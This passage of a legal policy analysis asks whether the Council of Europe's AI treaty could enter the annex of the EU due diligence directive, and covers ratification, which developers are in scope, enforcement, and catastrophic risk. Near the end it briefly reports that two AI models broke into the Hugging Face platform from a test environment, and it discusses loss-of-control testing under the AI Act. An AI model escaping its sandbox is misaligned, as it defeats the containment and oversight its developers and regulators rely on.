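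The EU cannot ratify ILO conventions itself, because the ILO's constitution reserves this to states. In a 1993 opinion on an ILO convention about chemicals (Opinion 2/91), the Court of Justice concluded that the EU could act through its member states instead. The Council of the EU took a similar approach in March 2024, two months before it adopted the due diligence directive, when it invited member states to ratify an ILO convention on violence and harassment at work (*Council Decision (EU) 2024/1018*). By contrast, the EU can join the AI treaty itself, and its member states may not join without permission.

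Member states have been slow to ratify the two safety conventions. In October 2022, 16 had yet to ratify one or both, the trade unions complained in a statement reported in Paulic's *16 Member States not complying with latest ILO conventions*. Italy, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, France and Greece have since ratified the conventions they were missing. Austria, Estonia, Germany, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Romania have still not ratified Convention 155, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, whose latest entry for that convention dates from April 2026.

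According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the promotional framework for occupational safety and health*, with entries up to June 2026, nine member states have not ratified Convention 187: Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Romania. Eleven member states have ratified only one of the two conventions or neither.

If five countries complete the set every three and a half years, the last of these 11 would do so in late 2033. This projection is rough, and the last few countries may take much longer. Convention 155 dates from 1981 and Convention 187 from 2006, so the Commission could wait a long time to add even the two treaties the directive names.

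These conventions also provide an argument against the functional reading. According to ETUC, governments use EU safety law as their excuse for not ratifying them. If it were enough for every member state to be bound by equivalent standards, that law might have let the Commission add the conventions at once. Under recital 32, however, the Commission has to wait for ratification.

Supporters of the functional reading can fairly answer that EU safety law is separate from the conventions, whereas Article 216(2) binds the member states to the AI treaty itself. But recital 32 still suggests that the legislators cared about formal ratification, not only about what companies and governments already had to do.

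The UN disability convention meets the requirement on either reading. The EU joined in 2010, and Ireland became the last member state to ratify in 2018, more than 11 years after the convention was adopted. The AI treaty would also meet it on either reading if the EU allowed its member states to join and all of them did.

The convention is also a more practical candidate for the annex than the AI treaty. Article 27 covers work and employment, including discrimination in recruitment. The Commission could probably use point (a) to cite it beside the listed prohibition of unequal treatment in employment. That would settle whether a company must look for bias against disabled applicants in a hiring system under the directive, without needing the AI treaty.

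The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, shows why the functional reading needs limits. The EU joined in 2023, but only for matters within its exclusive competence: its own institutions and staff, judicial cooperation in criminal cases, and asylum. After Latvia ratified, five member states had still not ratified: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the convention was incompatible with the country's constitution.

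The convention's article on sexual harassment would be relevant to many employers, but on the literal reading the Commission could not cite it, because five states had not ratified the convention. A functional reading gives the same result if it counts only the parts of a treaty that the EU joined. The EU did not join this part on behalf of employers across Europe, so Article 216(2) does not bind Bulgaria to it. If the functional reading instead treated any EU ratification as covering the whole treaty, the Commission could bring in obligations that Bulgaria's Constitutional Court had rejected. This problem does not arise for the AI treaty, because the EU concluded all of it.

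Latvia's parliament voted in October 2025 to leave the Istanbul Convention, but the president sent the law back and parliament postponed a final decision. The directive does not cover a state that ratifies a treaty and then withdraws. The ratification requirement probably has to be met only when the Commission adopts the delegated act, so a treaty already in the annex would stay there if a state later withdrew. Point (b) would not allow the Commission to remove it, because one country's withdrawal does not modify, replace or end the treaty.

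The Marrakesh Treaty is the closest match to the AI treaty. It was adopted in 2013 under the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, and requires exceptions to copyright so that blind people can get books in formats they can use. Several governments argued that the member states should join alongside the EU. In 2017, the Court of Justice held in Opinion 3/15 that the EU had exclusive competence, and the EU ratified alone the following year.

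The Marrakesh Treaty is a useful check on the two readings, although a copyright treaty is unlikely to be added to the annex. On the functional reading, all 27 member states have "ratified" it. WIPO's practice gives this reading some support, because WIPO counts the EU as one contracting party but includes its member states when it reports how many countries the treaty covers. This practice describes the legal position well, but it also shows that being covered by a treaty is different from having ratified it.

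The Marrakesh Treaty had applied to the EU for almost five years when the negotiators agreed on the directive in December 2023. They may not have had it in mind, but EU lawyers already knew of treaties that the EU joins without its member states. This makes it harder to treat the wording of Article 3(2) as an accident.

### Treaties already in the annex that would fail the test

Most of the human rights treaties in the annex would meet this requirement. All 27 member states have ratified the two UN Covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the eight ILO conventions listed there. The exception is the 2014 protocol to the ILO's Forced Labour Convention, which the annex names in the same line as the convention.

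The protocol requires states to prevent forced labour, protect its victims and give them access to remedies. It also requires them to support due diligence by companies, which makes it a natural choice for this directive. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2014 to the Forced Labour Convention, 1930* lists only 20 member states as parties, in a record with entries up to March 2026. Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia are missing. Greece was also missing when the directive was adopted in 2024, and did not ratify until 2026.

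The annex lists the protocol even though it does not meet the governments' own 2022 test. The negotiators may have treated the protocol as part of the 1930 convention, or they may have decided it deserved an exception.

The Nagoya Protocol, on access to genetic resources and the sharing of profits from them, is probably another exception. The EU joined in 2014, but several member states took years to follow, and some still have not joined, apparently including Italy. The annex also includes the protocol in a more qualified way. Companies must avoid harming biological diversity in line with the law that applies where they operate, "including the obligations of" the protocol. A company could argue that those obligations are not part of the applicable law in a country that has not joined.

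These entries are still valid. The ratification condition limits only how the Commission may use a power that the Parliament and the Council of the European Union gave it, not what those two institutions may legislate. They wrote the annex and the condition in the same directive, and they can change either by passing another one.

The annex already lists the forced labour protocol as an instrument, but the annex's entry on forced labour cites only the 1930 convention and one of the UN Covenants. The Commission could not add a reference to an article of the protocol to that entry, because it would have to use point (a) and seven member states have not ratified the protocol. The Commission also could not restore the protocol to the annex if the legislators removed it.

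Supporters of the functional reading might use the protocol to argue that the legislators did not consider ratification by every state essential to legitimacy. On this argument, legislators who accepted a treaty that eight states had not ratified can hardly object to one that will bind all 27. This has some force as a political argument for listing the AI treaty, but it fails as a legal argument because the legislators can make exceptions themselves without allowing the Commission to do so.

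The protocol's history is also a reason not to count on the member states to meet the condition later. In November 2015 the EU authorised them to ratify it, as it might one day authorise them to join the AI treaty, and encouraged them to do so quickly. More than ten years later, seven had not ratified it, although it deals with forced labour, which every member state already prohibits.

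## Other ways to bring the treaty into due diligence law

The Parliament and the Council of the European Union could add the AI treaty to the annex, as they did with the forced labour protocol, because the ratification condition does not bind them. Softer options include the Commission citing the treaty in its due diligence guidelines or a member state writing parts of it into national law.

### Amending the annex by legislation

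The legislators could list the treaty by adding one line to the annex. This would need a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. The Parliament or the governments can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons.

One line would achieve little, because the treaty contains hardly any right that a company could abuse. But the legislators, unlike the Commission, can write a new prohibition and cite the treaty beside it, as they did with ILO Convention 111. If they also listed the treaty as an instrument, a new point in the list of rights might read:

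> 17. The prohibition of presenting an artificial intelligence system to a person as a human being, interpreted in line with Article 15(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 5 September 2024.

This would cover the retailer whose chatbot poses as a human recruiter, which the treaty's name alone probably would not.

The legislators could also change the ratification condition, for example from "ratified by" to "binding on" all member states. Once the AI treaty was in force, the Commission could use a delegated act to cite the treaty's Article 11 beside the right to privacy. The new wording would also apply to other treaties that the EU joins without its member states, so governments would have to consider more than AI.

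### The review due in 2031

Article 36(2) of the European Union's due diligence directive requires the Commission to report on how the law is working by 26 July 2031, and every five years after that. The first report must assess whether the annex needs to change, "including in light of international developments", and whether it should cover further harms, "in particular adverse impacts on good governance". The Commission has to attach a legislative proposal only "if appropriate".

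The AI treaty is an international development, and the review clause sets no conditions on whether it covers the same subject matter as a listed instrument or who has ratified it. By 2031 the treaty may be in force, and the parties' first reports may show what they have done about private companies.

The treaty's connection to "good governance" is less clear, because the directive does not define the term. When the Parliament asked for a due diligence law in 2021, it used the phrase mainly for bribery and corruption, and little of the treaty would fit that meaning. If good governance includes how well public institutions work, Article 5 of the treaty, on democratic institutions and public debate, fits much better. The words "in particular" suggest that governance is only one example, so the Commission could examine other kinds of harm.

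Suppose a company sells an AI system that floods a ministry's public consultations with comments from invented citizens. The system damages the way the government makes decisions, but it would be hard to name a person for whom the company had abused a right listed in the annex. A governance category could cover this kind of harm.

The legislators would need to change more than the annex, though. The directive recognises only two kinds of adverse impact, environmental and human rights, so they would have to add a third to its definitions. They would also have to state what a company must not do, and the treaty's Article 5 is little help because it only requires states to protect their institutions. A rule against undermining public debate would have to distinguish the invented citizens from a campaign group that uses a chatbot to draft its leaflets. Companies could fairly object to a rule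 that left that distinction to each national authority.

The Commission will also have little evidence of how companies use the annex when its report is due. A company that must publish a due diligence statement for the calendar year 2030 has until the end of 2031 to do so, five months after the report's deadline. If the Commission proposed a change at once, and negotiations took between one year (as for the 2026 cuts) and 27 months (as for the original directive), the change would pass between mid-2032 and late 2033. Member states would then need time to put it into national law, perhaps another two years.

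### The annex to the Batteries Regulation

The Batteries Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1542) is another EU due diligence law with a list of international instruments. From 18 August 2027, companies that put batteries on the EU market must examine their cobalt, natural graphite, lithium and nickel supply chains and have an independent body verify their work. Companies with turnover below €40 million are exempt unless they belong to a larger group.

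Annex X of the regulation begins with these materials. It then lists the risks that companies must look for, such as water pollution, child labour and discrimination, and the international instruments that cover those risks. The Commission can amend the list of instruments by delegated act to reflect international developments in standards on due diligence, the environment and social rights.

This power does not depend on ratification. The list already includes texts that no state could ratify, such as the Ten Principles of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for companies. Consent by a state or the EU matters for one entry, which covers any other environmental convention "binding upon the Union or its Member States". Such a convention would qualify even if the EU had joined it without its member states.

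That wording also supports the literal reading of the due diligence directive. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Batteries Regulation in July 2023, five months before they reached a deal on the directive, so they had recently used a formula that counted the EU's own participation.

The AI treaty would still fit poorly in Annex X. A battery maker has to examine risks only in its supply chain for the listed materials. The Commission can add materials or risks only in view of progress in battery technology or changes to the EU's law on conflict minerals, so it could not add AI as a separate risk. At most, if a cobalt mine used AI to choose its workers, Article 10 of the treaty might help a battery maker recognise discrimination. The developer of the AI system would have no duties under the regulation.

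### Whether the legislators would reopen the directive

The main argument for keeping the directive small is cost. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 amendments cite a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". They argue that the law works best for the largest companies, which have the most influence over suppliers and the most money to spend on checks. They also describe a "trickle-down effect", in which large companies pass the work on to smaller ones that the law does not cover. The amendments therefore limit the information a company may request from business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees.

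In its *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), the German chemical industry association VCI told the Commission that the annex should not grow, because it already contains many concepts better suited to states than to companies. The AI treaty, which places duties on governments, is a good example of what VCI objects to.

Critics think the 2026 cuts removed protections that victims need. *Breakdown* (2025), an analysis by the sustainability non-profit Preferred by Nature, concludes that people will find it harder to sue in practice, especially across borders. The amendments ended the EU-wide basis for liability and removed a rule that helped trade unions and other organisations bring claims for victims. Companies must now review their due diligence at least every five years, instead of every year. That is a very long time in AI,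 although a company must still act sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that new risks have arisen.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fitting a technology lens* suggests listing more conventions in the annex, so that technology companies would have to consider the full range of rights they affect. It objects that naming some rights and leaving the rest to a catch-all clause creates an artificial hierarchy among them.

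The argument from cost is weaker for the AI treaty than for most additions, because an entry about AI would give a food company almost no extra work unless it used AI in ways that affected people's rights. The argument for extension is also weaker for this treaty. The critics mostly want to restore rules that had clear effects, such as the liability regime, whereas the AI treaty would do little without a new prohibition beside it.

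A proposal to add the AI treaty would also carry a risk for supporters, because it would give opponents a chance to shorten the annex. The United States is already pressing for a narrower law. In earlier negotiations, according to Preferred by Nature, the Commission and the governments wanted only to soften the duty to carry out a climate transition plan, but the Parliament wanted to abolish the plan altogether and prevailed. Those negotiations left the annex unchanged. The risk may be different by 2031, because the EU will have a new Parliament and Commission by then.

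### Commission guidelines

The Commission could cite the treaty much sooner in the guidelines it must issue under Article 19 of the directive. It consulted the public from 12 June to 14 August 2026, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU/Global* (2026). Agence Europe's *Due diligence* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to publish a communication in the first quarter of 2027.

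The guidelines due by July 2027 must cover the risks of particular products and services and point companies to useful sources of information. They could cite the treaty for either purpose. They could also cite HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA would probably help companies more than the treaty because it sets out steps to follow. The Commission must also issue guidance for particular sectors, which has no deadline and could cover AI.

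Guidelines do not bind companies, but they can help authorities interpret the rights already in the annex, which is most of what listing the treaty would achieve. For example, they could advise a company to consider Article 11 of the treaty when it checks whether an AI system interferes with privacy. Member states would not have to ratify anything first.

An authority could ignore this advice more easily than an entry in the annex. Still, Mondaq's *European Commission opens consultation on CS3D implementation guidelines* predicts that the guidelines will become an important tool for companies and authorities, and Linklaters' *EU CSDDD Commission consults on implementation guidelines* says they will probably matter in national courts too. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argued in a response to the consultation (IHRB, 2026) that, after the 2026 cuts, whether the directive works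 will depend heavily on the guidelines.

The Commission asked in its questionnaire whether the guidelines should give examples of harms. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, requested examples concerning freedom of expression, access to information and peaceful assembly in its *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) Guidelines* (2026). AI can affect all of these, though FIDH did not mention AI or the treaty. VCI also wanted examples, linked to types of product or service and focused on harms that are severe, widespread or hard to remedy. An example about a dangerous AI model would meet VCI's request without adding anything to the annex.

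AI will have to compete with other topics for space in the guidelines. IHRB concentrated on migrant workers, fair prices for suppliers and conflict zones, while ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law group, wanted the guidelines to clarify how many environmental harms the annex covers. The questions VCI answered about digital technology were about using it for due diligence, such as tracking raw materials by satellite, so the Commission may not yet think of AI as something companies need to investigate.

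### National laws that go further

Member states need the EU's permission to join the treaty, but that requirement alone does not prevent them from copying the treaty's principles into national law. The directive and the AI Act limit how far they can do so.

Article 4 of the directive bars member states from introducing due diligence duties that differ from its central rules. The 2026 amendments extended this ban, which now covers how companies identify, rank and address harms, handle complaints, monitor their measures and report. States may still adopt stricter rules on other matters, or more specific rules on particular "products, services or situations".

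Article 4 bars member states from diverging from certain provisions of the directive, but the annex and the definition of an adverse impact are not among them. A government could therefore argue that it may add the AI treaty to its own version of the annex. However, a longer annex changes what companies must look for, and the duty to identify harms is one of the protected provisions. Recital 38 of the amendments gives the aim as ensuring that member states "do not go beyond" the directive, which favours the view that governments may not add treaties. A national annex with an extra treaty would be open to challenge.

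A narrow law would be legally safer. Recital 38 mentions "emerging specific risks" as a reason to leave states some freedom, and parts of AI fit that description well. A state might require due diligence on AI hiring tools, or on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A general duty on all AI developers would be harder to defend, because the recital excludes rules on due diligence in "an entire sector". But it also permits rules on "specific sectors of activity", and it does not explain how the two differ.

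The AI Act may be the greater obstacle. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it allows them to. A national duty to investigate a model before release could count as such a restriction, even if the due diligence directive permitted it.

The treaty may be easier to use under existing national laws. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law covers serious violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms, as well as harm to people's health and safety, and has no list of treaties. A French court could therefore consult the AI treaty when applying that law, without any amendment. But the directive lets states adjust their older laws to match it, so France could replace this open wording with the EU's closed list.

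## Which AI developers and which activities the directive reaches

However the AI treaty entered the annex, the entry would matter only to companies that the due diligence directive covers. Article 2 of the European Union's directive has one test for companies formed in the EU and another for all others:

- An EU company must have more than 5,000 employees on average and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover.
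- A non-EU company must have more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Its number of employees does not matter.

The company must meet its test in two consecutive financial years. The test for a group's ultimate parent uses the group's combined figures, so an American developer cannot avoid the directive by selling to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary.

The employee test applies only to EU companies because many foreign companies do not publish how many people they employ, and countries define employees differently, according to the European Commission's FAQ *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*. The test has an odd effect on AI, where a company with a small staff can earn a great deal. A French developer with 3,000 employees and €10 billion in sales would be exempt, while an American one with the same staff and €2 billion in EU sales would be covered.

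A lower threshold applies to companies that earn royalties from franchises or similar licences. They must have more than €75 million in royalties and €275 million in turnover, and for non-EU companies both must come from the EU. The licences must also ensure a common identity, a common business concept and uniform methods, as in a fast-food chain. Licensing a language model to a bank does not meet this requirement, because the bank keeps its own identity and business concept.

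The directive is also slow to cover a company that grows quickly. For non-EU companies, the test uses turnover in the financial year before the last one. When the duties begin in July 2029, that will be 2027 for a company that uses calendar years, and the two-year rule probably means 2026 counts as well. On the same reading, a developer that first passed €1.5 billion in 2028 would have no duties until 2031.

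### Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral

Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta each have well over $100 billion in annual revenue. If a euro is worth $1.15, the threshold is about $1.7 billion, so each would exceed it if just 2% of its sales came from the EU. Companies tend to report revenue for Europe or a wider region, not for the EU, but the margin is so large that all three are almost certainly covered.

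OpenAI probably is too. If its revenue were $50 billion a year, about 3.5% of that would have to come from the EU at $1.15 to the euro, and between 3% and 4% at any exchange rate from $1.00 to $1.33. If its revenue were only $35 billion, the required share would be about 5%, which is still low for a market of some 450 million people. There appears to be no public figure for OpenAI's EU revenue.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic passes the threshold, because neither its EU turnover nor the EU's share of its sales appears to be public. It would need worldwide revenue of about $17 billion a year if a tenth came from the EU, or $8.6 billion if a fifth did. Accounting could also matter, because a developer that sells through a cloud company may count as revenue either everything the customer paid or only its own portion. The directive generally follows the accounting rules that a non-EU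 company already uses.

Mistral, the French developer, is almost certainly outside the directive, because its workforce is far below 5,000. Higher sales alone would not change this.

Developers that give their models away may also be exempt, since a free model can spread across Europe without producing any turnover there. In its 2031 review, the Commission must consider lower thresholds and special treatment for "high-risk sectors", which could bring in smaller AI developers. The directive does not specify those sectors.

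### A developer's own operations and its suppliers

A covered company must look for harm in its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of its business partners within its "chain of activities". The directive does not define "own operations". Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025), in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You’ve Never Heard Of*, take the term to mean whatever a company does directly, including designing, producing and selling its products.

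On that view, training a model, testing it and using it inside the company all count, wherever they happen. Google DeepMind's research in London counts for Alphabet because DeepMind is a subsidiary. This scope is broader than that of the EU's declaration under the AI treaty, which does not mention development.

The upstream part of the chain covers suppliers and anyone who helps develop the product or service. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* gives data centre operators and hardware manufacturers as examples of suppliers whose environmental practices an AI provider might have to check. BSR, a sustainability consultancy, also points to forced or child labour in electronics and the mining of cobalt and lithium. The directive suits these problems well because they closely resemble those a clothing brand or carmaker faces.

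The upstream rules can also reach developers that are too small for the directive to cover directly. If a large European bank built its customer service on a Mistral model, Mistral would be the bank's supplier, and the bank would have to consider harm arising from Mistral's work on that service. The bank might ask Mistral for safety test results or a contractual promise.

But the bank would have limited leverage. It could request only necessary information and, because Mistral has fewer than 5,000 employees, could ask Mistral only for what it could not reasonably get elsewhere. Mistral could also withhold trade secrets, except for information essential to identifying harm. In any case, a bank is poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

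### Hosted models, open models and misuse

Downstream, the chain covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a company's *product*, and only when a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf. The upstream part of the definition mentions both goods and services. The German Bar Association's *Position Paper No. 49/2026* (2026) accordingly says that the directive does not cover downstream services. The association was arguing that law firms should not have to vet their clients, but AI companies could use the same argument.

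When a developer runs a model on its own servers and users reach it through a website or programming interface, the developer produces every answer itself. Running the model is therefore part of its own operations, and the downstream definition is not needed to cover it. This is also true if the developer rents the servers, in which case their owner is a supplier.

A customer's own business falls outside the developer's chain of activities. Suppose an insurer uses the hosted model to reject claims unfairly. Its contract with the developer makes it a business partner, but its claims handling is not part of the chain because the insurer is not distributing anything on the developer's behalf.

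Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model (the numbers that make it work) and run it on their own computers. Training, testing and deciding to publish the model are the developer's own operations. A website that stores and distributes the weights for the developer may be part of the developer's chain of activities, if the weights count as a product. Someone who copies the model, removes its safeguards and republishes it for their own purposes is not part of that chain. The developer cannot recall those copies, so due diligence would have to happen before the release.

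The downstream chain also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of products subject to certain export controls, once an authority has approved their export. If the EU ever placed the weights of dangerous models under such controls, this exception could cover the distribution of those models.

If a private individual uses either kind of model to plan an attack, the chain of activities does not cover that use, because the individual is not a business partner. The developer has a duty only if the resulting harm counts as an impact of its own operations.

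### Whether harm from a product's use counts

The Commission's FAQ supports a broad reading of the directive. On harm from the use of products and services, it says companies must identify impacts "linked to their own operations" and change their business where necessary, including how they design products. Allison-Hope and Pielemeier conclude that the directive covers harm from the use of technology. They argue that the short list of downstream activities limits only what companies must check about business partners, and that consumers are not business partners. BSR reads the FAQ in much the same way.

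The directive's text gives this reading some support. Article 10 lists changes to "design and distribution practices" among the measures a company may have to take. The definition of stakeholders, which the legislators rewrote in 2026, still includes people whose rights a company's products and services could directly affect. It would be strange for a company to consult those people about harms it was free to ignore.

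One argument for a narrow reading comes from the negotiations. FIDH noted that neither the Parliament's position nor the governments' explicitly mentioned product use. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's December 2023 letter, *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology*, asked for downstream due diligence on technology, including generative AI tools. For downstream activities, the final definition still mentions only distribution, transport and storage. The University of Oslo's *Sustainability Check*, an essay by a master's student, criticised the omission of product use because technologies such as surveillance tools do much of their harm after the sale.

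A developer could also make two arguments from the directive's text. Article 8 covers impacts "arising from" a company's operations, which sounds narrower than the FAQ's "linked to". Article 10 requires companies to consider who causes a harm, and it lists the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners, but not its users. The second argument is weaker, because that list helps a company choose its measures and does not define which harms count.

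The FAQ can't settle the dispute because it does not bind courts and predates the 2026 cuts. Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission publishes FAQs on CSDDD* (2024) dates it to 25 July 2024. The FAQ also leaves open when a harm is "linked" to a company's operations, and Allison-Hope and Pielemeier themselves accept that where this link ends will depend on the context.

The broad reading is better where the developer's own choices contribute to the harm. If a hosted model gives a user working instructions for disabling a hospital's computers, it would be artificial to attribute the danger to patients only to the user, because the developer trained the model, chose its safeguards and generated the answer. If the user only has the model correct the spelling in a threatening letter, the developer's connection to the harm is very weak. An open model falls somewhere between these cases because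 the developer has no part in the particular misuse, but it decided to release the model and could have tested it first.

The Commission could repeat its view in the guidelines due by July 2027, though it will face resistance. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, asks in *A reduction program with a clear target* (2026) that the guidelines not extend the directive's "practical reach". Supporters of the broad reading would answer that the guidelines would only explain what the directive already requires.

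### Supervision, fines and lawsuits

Each member state must appoint an independent authority to supervise companies. A non-EU company answers to the authority in the member state where it has a branch. If it has no branch, or has branches in more than one member state, it answers to the authority in the one where it earns most of its EU turnover. A subsidiary does not count as a branch, because it is legally separate from its parent. An American developer with an Irish subsidiary might therefore answer to a German or French authority, although the Irish authority would supervise the subsidiary if it were large enough to be covered itself.

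An authority can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a "substantiated concern", which anyone may submit. It can order a company to stop a breach, and it can take interim measures if there is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". Interim measures would be the most useful power against a dangerous model, but the authority would have to recognise the danger in time, and authorities set up mainly to examine supply chains may have little expertise in AI.

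People who have reason to think a company may harm them can also complain to the company directly. If the complaint is well-founded, the law treats the company as having identified the harm, and it must act.

Preferred by Nature points out that the original directive required each country to set its maximum fine at at least 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The amended Article 27 fixes the maximum at 3% in every country, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. The actual fine depends on factors such as the severity of the harm, earlier breaches and what the company gained. If the company does not pay on time, the authority must be able to name it publicly.

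Victims' right to sue now depends on national law, but the directive still helps those who have a claim. Member states must give them at least five years to bring it and ensure that the cost is not prohibitive. Victims can ask a court to halt the breach. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, which might include a developer's internal safety tests.

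Claims from outside the EU are harder. The 2026 amendments dropped the requirement that member states apply their liability rules even when foreign law governs the case. If a European company's AI system injured someone in Kenya, an EU court would often apply Kenyan law, which may contain no comparable duty. Recital 49 of the amending directive lets member states keep the old approach.

Article 12 requires a company to provide a remedy, even without a lawsuit, whenever it "has caused or jointly caused" actual harm, and does not mention fault. On its plain wording, a developer that had tested its model carefully could escape a fine and still have to put right the harm it caused. BusinessEurope argues that companies should have to provide a remedy only after a proven failure of due diligence.

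### When a more specific EU law prevails

Under Article 1(3), another EU law prevails over the directive if the two conflict, the other law pursues the same objectives, and its obligations are more extensive or more specific. It prevails only "to the extent of the conflict". The Commission's FAQ gives the EU's deforestation regulation as an example of a more specific law.

The AI Act shares the aim of protecting fundamental rights and is more specific on many points, especially in its duties for the most capable models. But the two laws would conflict only if obeying one meant breaking the other. If both require a developer to assess a risk, the developer can comply with both, perhaps with a single assessment.

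BusinessEurope wants the guidelines to specify which law takes precedence "in case of overlap", let companies reuse assessments made under other laws, and prevent double penalties. Reusing assessments is sensible, and Article 1(3) does not prevent it. But a general rule that the more specific law prevails whenever two laws overlap would go further than Article 1(3) does, and could leave the directive with little effect on AI.

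Allison-Hope and Pielemeier stress that the directive, unlike the AI Act, covers a company's operations around the world. Suppose an American developer covered by the directive offers a chatbot only in India, and neither the chatbot nor its output is used in the EU. The AI Act would generally not apply, so it could not conflict with the directive, and the developer would have full due diligence duties for the chatbot.

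## What listing would add on catastrophic risk

The due diligence directive already lists the right to life, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess dangers such as biological attacks and loss of human control. Listing the treaty would reduce catastrophic risk only if it made companies do something these two laws don't already require.

### The right to life under the directive

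The annex's entry on the right to life, which follows the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, includes one example of abuse, in which security guards kill someone because the company did not instruct or control them properly. Under the entry, abuse is not restricted to such cases, so it can also cover a product that kills people.

The UN Human Rights Committee reads the right to life broadly. In a 2018 general comment, it concluded that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private parties, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The comment also covers weapons of mass destruction and climate change. These duties belong to states, but they help define the right that the directive applies to companies. An AI model that could help somebody make a lethal pathogen poses much the same kind of threat as those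 the comment covers.

Mass death also ranks at or near the top on every measure of severity in the directive, from harm to human life to the number of people who "are or may be affected".

Companies could screen out catastrophic risks because they are unlikely. In the first mapping exercise under Article 8, a company looks for areas where harms are "most likely to occur and to be most severe". Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice every week, and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the same model will help to cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The pandemic risk averages 1,000 deaths a year, which may well be more than the bad advice causes. But if an area has to score highly on both likelihood and severity, the developer could leave the pandemic out of its in-depth assessment.

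It would be better to weigh severity and likelihood together. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has to choose which harms to address first starts with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irreversible. Article 9 of the directive ranks harms by "severity and likelihood" without explaining how to combine them. The Commission has to cover this ranking in the guidelines due by July 2027. A paragraph there advising companies not to dismiss a harm merely because it is unlikely might do more about catastrophic risk than listing the treaty.

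### The AI Act's rules on systemic risk

The AI Act's category of "systemic risk" comes closer to catastrophe. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely and could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, public security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

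Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties also apply to openly released models.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in the details. A developer that signs it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of them, the developer:

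1. tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be;
2. compares the result with limits that it has set in advance;
3. adds safeguards, or holds the model back, if the risk exceeds those limits;
4. reports its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

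The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

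How well this will work is uncertain. Developers largely set their own limits for acceptable risk. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the new powers began. That July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The article also describes a new confidential channel for whistle-blowers who work with AI developers.

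### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the part of the treaty with most bearing on dangerous AI. The risk management measures it requires of each party must, among other things:

- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how probable its impacts are;
- apply repeatedly throughout the system's life, with monitoring and documentation;
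- require testing, "where appropriate", before anyone makes the system available for first use and whenever someone significantly modifies it.

The Council of Europe adds in its explanatory report that the duration and reversibility of a harm are very important, and that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. All this suits catastrophic risk well enough. But Article 16 sets no level of risk at which anyone has to stop, and each party can decide which systems need an assessment and how to do it. The reference to "intended use" is also awkward, because no developer intends its model to help terrorists.

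Article 16(4) looks more promising, but it only requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report advises parties to consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable, and to have a procedure for lifting it once the risk has fallen.

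The paragraph also concerns *uses* of AI, so it might not cover a pause in training more powerful models. A company also could not carry out this duty, because only a public authority can forbid what other people do. If the treaty were listed, an authority might expect a developer to consider withdrawing a dangerous product, but the directive's own duty to prevent harm may already require that.

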